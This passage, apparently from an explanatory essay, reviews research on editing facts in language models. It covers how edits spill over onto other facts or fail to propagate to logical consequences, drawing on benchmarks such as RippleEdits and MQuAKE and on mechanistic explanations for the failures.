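Much of the damage to other facts about the same subject also seems to come from the editing method. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the edited model's attention concentrates too heavily on the edited subject. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In ten neighbouring layers of the edited GPT-J, they replaced these weights with those recorded from the unedited model, leaving all the edited MLP weights in place. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% in one test and 89.6%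 in another. If the edit had erased the subject's other properties, correcting the model's attention couldn't have restored them.

They then built this correction into the editing process by penalizing excessive attention to the subject during the search for a new value. In Llama 3 8B, this small change raised the score for other facts about the same subject from 29.4% to 47.7%, while 99.8% of the edits still succeeded. The score remained far below the unedited model's 92.7%.

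The remaining damage is the best evidence for shared storage. Even DiKE lowers the FINE-KED score by about ten points in Llama 3 and 16 in GPT-J. Huang and colleagues found more damage when the keys of the edited fact and its neighbours were more similar, and when the neighbours clustered more tightly. We would expect this if nearby facts share storage. But all five methods they tested are related to ROME and write to MLP weights, so the pattern could also be a common weakness of these methods.

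Propositional modularity doesn't specify how much spillover is too much. Someone who loses several memories after a blow to the head may still have stored them separately, so moderate spillover is compatible with discrete beliefs, particularly if better editing methods keep reducing it. A more serious problem would be a group of facts that changed together under every editing method, even though none followed from the others. ROME and fine-tuning mostly damage different facts, which counts against such a group among the facts tested so far. Ruling one out among facts about a single subject would require a wider range of precise methods.

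Editing Llama 3 with DiKE lowers its score by ten points, or about an eighth. If Henry forgot that his keys were in the refrigerator, and also forgot an eighth of everything else he knew about them, we would probably say that he had lost several beliefs at once, and we wouldn't conclude that he had never had separate beliefs about his keys.

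## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

An edit can change too little as well as too much. A model edited to place Rome in France could still place the Colosseum in Italy and pass every test for unwanted changes to other facts. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that also covers the facts that should change.

### Six tests of one edit

RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples. It has 2,000 edits that insert recent facts, 1,000 that insert false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 that insert false facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed. (The paper's abstract gives 5,000 edits, but its table lists 4,000.) Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Every question stays within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

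One of the edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark's six criteria apply to it as follows.

| Criterion | What should be true of the edited model |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | It lists Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | It includes Carminowe's profession among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | It names Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
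| Subject aliasing | It gives Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, the same new sibling |
| Preservation | It still lists Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | It still names the same woman as Prince's mother |

Preservation and relation specificity test for spillover, while the other four test propagation. The two compositional tests don't require any other stored fact to change, so they measure whether a model can combine the new fact with others when a question requires it. A clerk with a filing cabinet could find the professions of Prince's siblings by reading Prince's card and then each sibling's card. Logical generalization comes closer to testing whether a second fact has changed, because Carminowe's card has to list Prince as a sibling.

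### What the scores mean

Cohen and colleagues count an edit only if it worked, and a question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. Otherwise a model could fail simply because it had no information about Carminowe. This filter left only 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL, compared with 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3.

The filter also leaves each combination of model and method with its own set of questions. When Park and Jo ran 100 of the popular edits on several models, between 18 and 99 passed the check, depending on the model and method. They warn against comparing the resulting scores without accounting for this difference.

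Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, three methods that change a model's weights. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local edit. The methods' average scores across the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%.

Systems that fail in different ways can have similar average scores. Imagine a filing cabinet with one card for Prince, filed under both his names, and a clerk who reads only one card per question. It would fail logical generalization and both compositional tests but pass the other three, for an average of 50%. MEMIT's average for popular edits to GPT-2 XL was almost the same, at 49.6%. It had perfect scores for aliasing and preservation, 45.2% and 21.2% on the compositional tests, and 6.7% for logical generalization. The edited model combined facts more often than the cabinet would, but it scored 24.3% for relation specificity, which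 means it lost about three-quarters of the facts about the same subject that should have survived.

Some consequences of an edit follow much more reliably than others. Aliasing never scored below 86.8% for any model or editing method. Logical generalization usually scored far lower and depended heavily on the subject. After ROME edits to GPT-J, it scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

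Even when a model answers correctly, it may not have reasoned. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that the answer appears word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the propagation questions in its test set. In the Prince example, "Carminowe" answers the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records, and "Prince" answers the question about Carminowe's siblings. Edits can make a model repeat the new object in the wrong places, as in the experiments on "loud" facts, and on questions like these that repetition could be scored as correct.

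Cohen and colleagues also tried in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With the seven-billion-weight LLaMA, the average for random edits was 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME, and logical generalization for popular edits was 57.2%, compared with 22.0%. These results suggest that LLaMA could draw many of the inferences it failed to draw after a ROME edit. GPT-3 averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% but scored only 31.0% for logical generalization on popular edits, partly because it often declined to answer. On 100 randomly chosen logical questions, GPT-3 declined 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%.

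### Wrong answers instead of old ones

If an edit had no effect on related facts, the model would keep giving its old answers about them. To see how often this happened, Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method. They sorted the answers into old ones, evasive ones such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and ones that were wrong or irrelevant.

| Model | Method | Old answer | Evasive | Wrong or irrelevant |
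|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| | In-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| | In-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| | In-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every combination, at least 68% of the failures were evasive, wrong or irrelevant answers. The models had not simply ignored the edit.

An edit can fail to propagate in two ways, and the difference matters for separability. If the model still gives the old answer about a related fact, that fact looks like a separate item that the edit didn't update. If the model gives a new wrong answer, the edit has affected the related fact without correcting it, which would be surprising if the edit had replaced one separate item and changed nothing else. In most of ROME's failures, the old answer does not survive.

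In-context editing changes no weights, yet in LLaMA it kept the old answer even less often than ROME did. A new fact can evidently disturb a model's answers to related questions while the model is working them out, however its weights store those facts, so these results don't show that the facts share storage. The percentages also overstate how often the edit disturbed a fact that should have changed, because the samples came from the whole benchmark. That includes questions about preservation and relation specificity, where the old answer is correct and any failure counts as a change.

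An evasive answer is not always bad, either. Someone who learns that Prince and Nicholas Carminowe are siblings might reasonably become less sure who Prince's parents are.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. If an edit changes a model's answer for who is the British prime minister to Rishi Sunak, for example, the model should also change its answer for who is married to the prime minister. By the paper's corrected figures, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly before any edits. It gave the correct new answer to 7.4% after ROME edits and 7.0% after MEMIT edits.

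The benchmark has flaws that affect these numbers. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 672 of the 3,000 cases in the most widely used version leave out a step. One case is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings of the question ask about Mohler's own religion, so an edit that gives him a new employer need not change the answer. Even a perfect editing method might therefore fail about a fifth of the cases.

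Another flaw is that when researchers make many edits at once, an edit from one case can contradict a fact that another case relies on. For example, one case makes Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship. Zhong and colleagues found such conflicts in 2,013 of the unedited cases when only 100 cases were edited. The people who wrote the edits had overlooked some of their ripple effects. This problem doesn't affect the scores for ROME and MEMIT, which come from editing one case at a time. Missing steps alone can't explain a drop from 40.5% to about 7%.

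A model might fail a two-step question because it lacks one of the two facts or because it doesn't combine them. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each step as well as the whole question. If the question is which country the world's tallest building is in, an edit to the first step might make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, which changes the right answer to France. An edit to the second step might move the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The prompts encouraged GPT-J to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

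| ROME edit at layer 5 | Edited fact, reworded | Unedited fact | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step edited | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Second step edited | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |

If the model always combined the facts it had, and its errors on the two steps were independent, it would have answered about 84% of the questions correctly after edits to the first step and 60% after edits to the second. Its actual scores were far lower. Unedited models also do poorly on such questions (40.5% in *MQuAKE*), so editing isn't responsible for the whole gap. Still, most of the failures can't be due to a missing fact.

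He and colleagues then wrote each edit into six layers instead of one. For edits to the second step, this raised accuracy on two-step questions from 3.9% to 39.8%. But it lowered specificity on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%. They also observed that edited models gave the edit's answer in contexts where it didn't belong. At least some of the improvement may not be inference, because a model more inclined to answer "Spain" to almost anything would do better on the two-step question and worse on unrelated ones.

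*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-2 XL. After ROME edits, the model answered 61.5% of single-step questions but only 12.5% of multi-step ones. The paper calls the results of such edits "orphaned facts", which the model can recall but not reason with. The paper's own editing method, MCircKE, narrows the gap to about 25 percentage points.

### Newer methods and ChainEdit

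Weight-editing methods can make many more edits to a model than they could in 2023, but they have improved much less in logical generalization. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 popular edits from RippleEdits. AlphaEdit scored 21.0% for logical generalization, and the paper's own method, also called SUIT, scored 25.7%. ROME had scored 22.0% on LLaMA two years earlier, though on a different set of questions. Both newer methods scored zero on the second compositional test, in which the question refers to the edited subject only indirectly, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

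*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) gives overall RippleEdits scores for Qwen2.5-7B. ROME scored 14.5%, AlphaEdit 16.8%, and WISE, which keeps edits in an added side memory, 14.2%. Even the best method tested on this model, retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored only 43.8%.

The large exception is *ChainEdit*, which changes the consequences by editing each one separately. It first searches Wikidata for regularities between relations, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse. It then writes each candidate rule as a sentence, asks a language model whether the rule holds, and keeps those the model rates as true or usually true.

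In the paper's example, the requested edit makes Carol the father of Alice. The rule about mothers applies, so ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", ChainEdit adds a second edit that makes Mary the mother of Alice. A standard editor such as MEMIT then makes both edits together.

With Llama 3 8B, the additional edits raised MEMIT's logical generalization score from 18.6% to 58.7%. Across four editing methods and two models, scores rose from between 16.5% and 23.7% to between 55.6% and 65.7%. The additional edits did little harm to other facts about the same subject, and MEMIT's relation specificity score rose slightly, from 38.0% to 41.9%. But the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to one subject badly. A version modified to deal with this problem kept the rate at 98.2%.

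A model may also fail these tests because it lacks the intermediate facts or disagrees with Wikidata about them. If it places a university in a different city from the one Wikidata lists, it can reason correctly from an edit and still be marked wrong. *ChainEdit* therefore repeated the test using only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew. Without the extra edits, Llama 3's score on logical generalization was almost unchanged, rising from 19.3% to 19.5%. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised it to 33.1%. On the compositional tests, stating the fact raised the score from 33.2% to 68.4%, so missing or mismatched facts explain much more of the failure there than in logical generalization.

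ChainEdit makes a model's answers more consistent by adding the consequences of an edited fact one by one. This isn't inferential integration, which would require the model's facts to influence one another. The results are better evidence for separability, because adding the consequences did little further damage to the subject's other facts.

Comparisons between papers have to account for this difference. Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts as additional edits. With them, MEMIT scored 58.3% for logical generalization on Llama 3, and their own method, JNO, scored 72.1%. The MEMIT score is about three times the one *ChainEdit* reports without the extra edits, but it should be compared with the 58.7% that MEMIT achieved with the ChainEdit method. None of these higher scores measures how far a single edit spreads by itself.

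### Which consequences are the right ones?

All these scores depend on someone deciding what should follow from an edit, which is often unclear. *ChainEdit* discusses the rule that siblings have the same father. If an edit makes two people siblings, the first could acquire the second's father, or the reverse. Either change would make the model consistent, but they describe different situations. ChainEdit's rules can represent both, and the user chooses between them.

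RippleEdits has the same difficulty. In the Prince example, his mother is supposed to stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and by that rule Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's. A model could therefore get the example wrong by following the rule.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that such cases are common. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed asking which possible world where the claim is true is most similar to the actual one, but it's hard to say whether a Canadian Obama or an American Trudeau would be the smaller change. More ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he could live in many other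 places, and there is little reason to prefer one. And if the moon were made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock, or something even less plausible happened.

AGM, the classical theory of belief revision, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language and assumes that the agent sees everything that follows from them. If new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and keeps them all. If it contradicts them, the agent must give up enough of them to restore consistency, preferably those with the least explanatory power and informational value.

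After the edit that places Rome outside Italy, for example, an agent can't keep believing both that the Colosseum is in Rome and that it is in Italy. Under AGM, the agent should keep the more valuable belief, but there is no generally accepted method for deciding which belief that is.

AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, whereas Bayesian theories allow degrees. A Bayesian agent assigns each claim a probability and, on learning $E$, replaces the probability of every other claim $H$ with its probability given $E$:

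$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

This gives a definite answer even about Obama and Trudeau, provided we know what the agent thought beforehand. If the agent's opinions about the two men were independent, the odds of "both American" against "both Canadian" become

$$\frac{P(\text{Obama is American})\;P(\text{Trudeau is American})}{P(\text{Obama is Canadian})\;P(\text{Trudeau is Canadian})}$$

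An agent who is almost certain of Trudeau's and Obama's real nationalities can ignore the two probabilities that are close to 1. If it previously gave Trudeau one chance in 1,000 of being American and Obama one chance in 2,000 of being Canadian, it should now favour "both American" by two to one. If those two small probabilities were swapped, it should favour "both Canadian" by the same margin. The correct response to the edit therefore depends on tiny differences in what the model already believed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* reports that its researchers knew of no earlier editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account.

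The objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and we don't need a theory of belief revision to see that. Most questions that chain two facts together also have clear answers, because the edit changes one fact and gives no reason to doubt the other. But the scores for logical generalization may combine obvious consequences with debatable ones, so a score of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed 80% of the obvious ones.

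### An artificial world with known answers

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* also describes an experiment that avoids the problem. The researchers wrote a text about a partly invented world, trained a language model on it from scratch, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reader of the same text should believe after each edit.

The researchers took 100,000 facts about people and other subjects from Wikidata. They chose five pairs of relations in which one fact makes another more likely. Where people studied affects their occupation, for example, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. The text, 204 million tokens long, repeated facts with some random variation, so that it provided evidence and not certainty. The language model, with 83 million weights, learned more than 90% of the facts.

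The Bayesian model mostly counts. It starts as if it had seen every possible object $o$ once for a given subject $s$ and relation $r$, then adds the number of times $n_o$ that the text gives that object:

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

In one setting, an edit counts as 1,000 additional observations of the new fact. To find the probability of an occupation, the Bayesian model considers each school the person might have attended, and weights the occupations of that school's students by the probability that the person went there:

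$$p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose there are only two schools, and the text mentions nine times that a woman attended the first. The probability that she did is 10/11, or about 91%. If 5% of the first school's students and 80% of the second's become politicians, she has about a 12% chance of becoming one. An edit that moves her to the second school raises the probability that she went there to 1,001/1,011, or 99%. Her chance of becoming a politician should then rise to about 79%.

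The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning a small addition to its MLP weights, a method that earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. One edit changed the school of Grace Stone Coates. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited language model output the new school but didn't make the corresponding change to her occupation.

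This was typical. The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with the Bayesian model before and after edits that should change the most likely answer about a second fact.

| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Second fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, different subject | 91% | 90% |
| Second relation, different subject | 98% | 98% |

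These edits change the right answer about the second fact, so a model that kept all its old answers would score almost zero. A score of 1% therefore amounts to no correct propagation. The facts about other subjects hardly changed, so the edits were almost completely separable, at least between subjects. Facts stored independently of one another would produce much the same pattern. The Bayesian model determines the right answers, so a debatable view of what should follow from an edit can't explain the failure.

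The experiment is weaker evidence about what a language model could do if it had learned to reason. This model never learned the meanings of "not", "and" and "or", although its training text contained many sentences with those words and it could memorise them. Even before the edits, the probabilities it gave to a sentence and to its negation didn't add up to 1, and the error barely changed afterwards. So if the model accepts both an edited fact and its negation, editing isn't the cause.

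A similar doubt applies to the second facts. The text stated people's occupations directly, so the model could learn them one by one without learning that they depend on education. In that case, it would have had nothing to infer when somebody's school changed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* acknowledges that a larger model might do better. The tests in *ChainEdit* are stronger in this respect, because language models had rated its rules as true or usually true. Even so, without the extra edits, Llama 3 got only about a fifth of the logical questions right.

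## Why do some consequences follow an edit and others not?

If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the edited model nearly always names the same sibling when asked about him by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, but it often fails to list Prince among that sibling's siblings. Both consequences are equally obvious to a person. They may differ for the model because an edit changes whatever else depends on the same weights, and this only sometimes matches what follows from the new fact.

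### Gradient similarity

To test this explanation, researchers need a measure of how far two facts depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, use gradients. The gradient for a fact is a list with one number per weight, giving how quickly the probability of the right answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

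$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q_x$ and $a_x$ are a question about the fact to be edited and its original answer, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are the question and original answer for a related fact. At a similarity of 1, the same change to the weights would raise the probability of both answers most. At 0, a small change along one gradient leaves the other answer's probability almost unchanged.

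With a little calculus we can see why this might predict propagation. If an edit moved the weights a small step along the gradient $g_x$, the effect on the related fact, relative to the effect on the edited one, would be about

$$\frac{\Delta P_y}{\Delta P_x} \approx \frac{\lVert g_y \rVert}{\lVert g_x \rVert}\ \text{GradSim}(x, y)$$

If we count only the weights of one MLP matrix, and only one token in each prompt, the similarity splits into two factors:

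$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos(k_x, k_y)\ \cos(u_x, u_y)$$

Each $k$ is a key, and each $u$ is the direction in which the matrix's output must move to make the right answer more likely. So two facts affect each other most when both their keys overlap and their answers need similar outputs. Rome's and Milan's keys overlap in this way in the two-number example.

Real edits are larger than this and are meant to produce new answers, so Qin and colleagues tested the measure on them. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, using questions from RippleEdits. For each related question, they counted the correct answers among 50 sampled from the edited model and measured how much the edit had raised the probability of the correct new answer. The correlation between gradient similarity and these measures of propagation reached 0.85.

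The data points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity makes little difference within each one. For questions whose answers should stay the same, they found no significant correlation, and they take this to mean that the measure is specific to propagation. But if the measure reflects shared storage, an edit ought to disturb similar facts whether or not they should change, so this result doesn't fit that explanation very well.

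### Changes that logic forbids

Negated statements provide more interesting evidence, because gradient similarity and logic give different predictions for them. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both GPT-2 and LLaMA complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the probability of the negated statement rose almost in proportion to that of the edited one. The gradients of the two statements were very similar, as we would expect, since they share a subject and an answer.

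The edited models also tend to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The right answer would be Arabic, but in such cases the gradient for the edit's answer was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the right answer's gradient was. In a third test, the researchers edited Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, in one language and asked about the same fact in the other. The model usually failed, and the gradient similarities were mostly close to zero.

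Qin and colleagues summarise all three failures as cases of low similarity. That describes the failure between languages well, but the negated statements had high similarity. The negated statements are better evidence for the explanation, because the edit changed them in the direction expected from the shared weights, even though logic required the opposite.

The way the model originally stored its facts may be only part of the reason, though. ROME writes a value that pushes the output towards "Syria" whenever the model reads DiCaprio's name, and that alone could produce the wrong answers about negation and language. Language models of this size may also handle "not" badly even without editing.

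Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Two questions with similar wording, for instance, might have similar gradients and also respond to an edit in the same way, without the gradients causing the response. A causal test would change how much two facts share while keeping the facts themselves the same. The unlearning experiments that compared models with more and less shared structure come closer to such a test, but they removed knowledge and didn't test whether consequences followed.

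Similarity between hidden states predicts an edit's side effects better than gradient similarity does, and takes less computation to measure. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compare two facts by their hidden states at the last token of each subject, in one middle layer of the unedited model. They tested 1,000 pairs of facts, including facts on unrelated topics, in each of three models with five editing methods. The closeness of the hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how much editing one fact changed the other, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

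These correlations may overstate the relationship, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. They also measured how much an answer changed, not whether the change was correct. All five editing methods write to MLP weights through keys that depend closely on these hidden states, so the algebra of ROME already predicts the pattern. The result confirms the pattern in real models, including between unrelated facts, but it may not hold for other ways of changing a model.

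### Close keys and crowded neighbourhoods

More overlap doesn't always mean more propagation. Huang and colleagues examined this in GPT-J, using ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods. They made one edit at a time and checked which related facts changed correctly. On average, 62.5% did. This figure can't be compared with the usual scores for logical generalization, which are much lower, because they constructed their own sets of related facts.

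They then divided the edits into thirds according to how close the keys of the related facts were to the key of the edited fact. Propagation was highest when the keys were moderately close. Propagation could fall again when they were very close, particularly if the related facts needed different new answers. For facts that should stay the same, damage was greater when the keys were closer.

A property of matrices explains why very close keys could be a problem. If the edited matrix $W + \Delta$ has to give the values $v_i$ and $v_j$ for the keys $k_i$ and $k_j$, then

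$$\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert \le \lVert W + \Delta \rVert\ \lVert k_i - k_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert W + \Delta \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any key. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for whole groups of facts. After an edit that moves Rome to France, a model needs to output "France" as its country and "French" as its language. If the two prompts produce almost the same key, only a matrix with very large weights can output two clearly different values. A smaller edit would push both answers towards "France", much as the edited models gave "Syria" as DiCaprio's language.

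Gradient similarity was associated with more propagation for most methods, and less strongly with damage. The clearest predictor of damage was how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay the same cluster. Tighter clustering was not associated with a comparable gain in propagation.

Protecting a close neighbour also requires a larger edit, which is more likely to damage other outputs. If the neighbour's output must not change at all, and the cosine between its key and the edited one is $d$, the edit must be at least $1/\sqrt{1-d^2}$ times as large as it would otherwise need to be. For Milan in the earlier example, where $d$ is 0.6, this factor is only 1.25, but it rises to 3.2 when $d$ is 0.95.

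These patterns are also correlations, as Huang and colleagues point out, because they measured differences that already existed between facts. Their editing method provides a little causal evidence. It penalises edits that give very different values to facts with close keys, and without this penalty, its logical generalization score on Llama 3 fell from 72.1% to 61.2%. It also penalises large changes near facts that should stay the same, and without that penalty, relation specificity fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. But the method adds the related facts as separate edits, so these results show how to make several edits compatible and don't explain why a single edit spreads.

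### Facts learned in one direction

Some consequences don't follow because the model has nothing to connect them with the edit. In the best-known example, which involves fine-tuning rather than editing, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023, *The Reversal Curse*) trained GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

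The failure also occurs in the other direction. After training on statements that put the name first, the model never gave the correct name in response to a description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried several remedies, including more paraphrases, larger models and extra examples of facts stated in both orders, but none helped.

The pattern is similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities tested, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, although it had ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text put the parent or the celebrity first, and the model may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

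GPT-4 easily concludes that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. It has difficulty when the statement is stored in its weights, and ROME's problem with Tim Cook and Apple also arises there. This makes sense in the key–value picture, because what the model learns under the key for "Uriah Hawthorne" does not change what it retrieves with the key it forms after reading "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*".

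Edits fail in opposite ways on negations and reversals. A change to a statement wrongly carries over to its negation because the two share a subject. The same change fails to carry over to the reversed statement, which means the same thing but starts from a different subject.

Later work found that the curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80% on one version of the reversal test, and Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. One-way storage is therefore a product of ordinary training, not a property of every network.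 But training in both directions teaches the reversal directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can infer one direction from the other.

### Facts consulted too late

A model can fail to answer a two-step question even when it has both facts, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to use them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where these steps happen. They copied a hidden state from the question into another prompt, designed to make the model describe an unnamed item. If the model then described John Lennon, the hidden state contained information about him.

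In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, middle entities such as Lennon first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the end of the phrase that refers to them. The final answer appeared around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. The model therefore has to look up the second fact in the layers that remain after it identifies the middle entity. In four of the six models tested, the middle entity appeared later on average when the model got the question wrong.

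Biran and colleagues also gave the model more layers of processing by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the answers that a model had got wrong despite having learned both facts. They counted a success if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 choices, so some successes may be luck. Still, the result suggests that the early layers often contain a fact that the later ones can't supply.

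This matters for editing because the usual methods change early or middle layers. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-J is edited to make Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

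When a question names Spain, the unedited GPT-J retrieves information about it at the word "Spain", using MLPs in early layers. When the question only implies Spain, information about the country builds up at the end of the prompt and peaks in layers 15 to 17. Removing that information in the layers just after the peak made the right answer less likely. MLPs in layers 17 to 21 seem to handle this retrieval, and an edit to the early layers leaves them unchanged.

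If so, an edit should work much better when it changes the first fact in a chain than when it changes the second. With PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT, the edited model answered 64.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact and 2.9% when it changed the second. ROME shows the same asymmetry.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then made another edit in the deeper layers, using a two-step prompt. This raised accuracy on a subset of the *MQuAKE* benchmark from 15.9% to 28.4%.

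| Edits to GPT-J | Two-step and longer questions |
|---|---|
| Early layers only (PMET) | 15.9% |
| Early layers, with an added two-step prompt | 15.1% |
| Early and deep layers, direct prompts only | 17.7% |
| Early and deep layers, with a two-step prompt in the deep ones | 28.4% |

The extra edit helped only when it combined the deep layers with the right kind of prompt, which is better evidence for the explanation than a correlation would be. But the researchers built their prompts from facts in the same benchmark, so the model may have been trained on something close to the test questions.

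Oddly, what we would call one belief about Spain's capital seems to exist in the model at least twice, once for questions that name Spain and once for questions that refer to it indirectly. An edit can change either one without changing the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced the failure in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on made-up facts. The training text stated every fact directly but used only some in two-step questions. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been used in other such questions. If the second fact had appeared only as a direct statement, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

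The upper layers had learned only to convert an answer into output, because the lower layers retrieve the answer to a direct question. A two-step question also requires the upper layers to retrieve a fact, which they had not learned to do from direct statements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model ran through the same weights twice. After this change, the model could answer all types of two-step questions, presumably because it could retrieve the same stored fact at either step.

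An edit usually consists of a single direct statement, so the new fact may be like those that this small model could recall but not use. Facts learned in ordinary training also differ in whether a model can use them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. In one test, a model learns to associate Paris with "crab", and the researchers check whether it extends this to Munich, which requires using something it already knows about the cities. The researchers could predict success better from how easily a simple linear classifier read the relevant facts from the model's activations before this training than from how well the model recalled them.

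Some failures have nothing to do with stored facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, that were given all the information they needed in the prompt: three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. With three possible answers, the best models were right only about half the time, compared with a third by chance, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Editing researchers often use models of about this size. If a model can't combine two facts in its prompt without writing out the steps, its failure to combine an edited fact with an old one is weak evidence of how it stores either.

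### The state between Dallas and Austin

Larger or better-trained models sometimes complete both steps internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. This let them trace which features contributed to the answer.

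Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers tested whether the model itself worked this way by suppressing features in it. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model output the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model output something that wasn't a capital.

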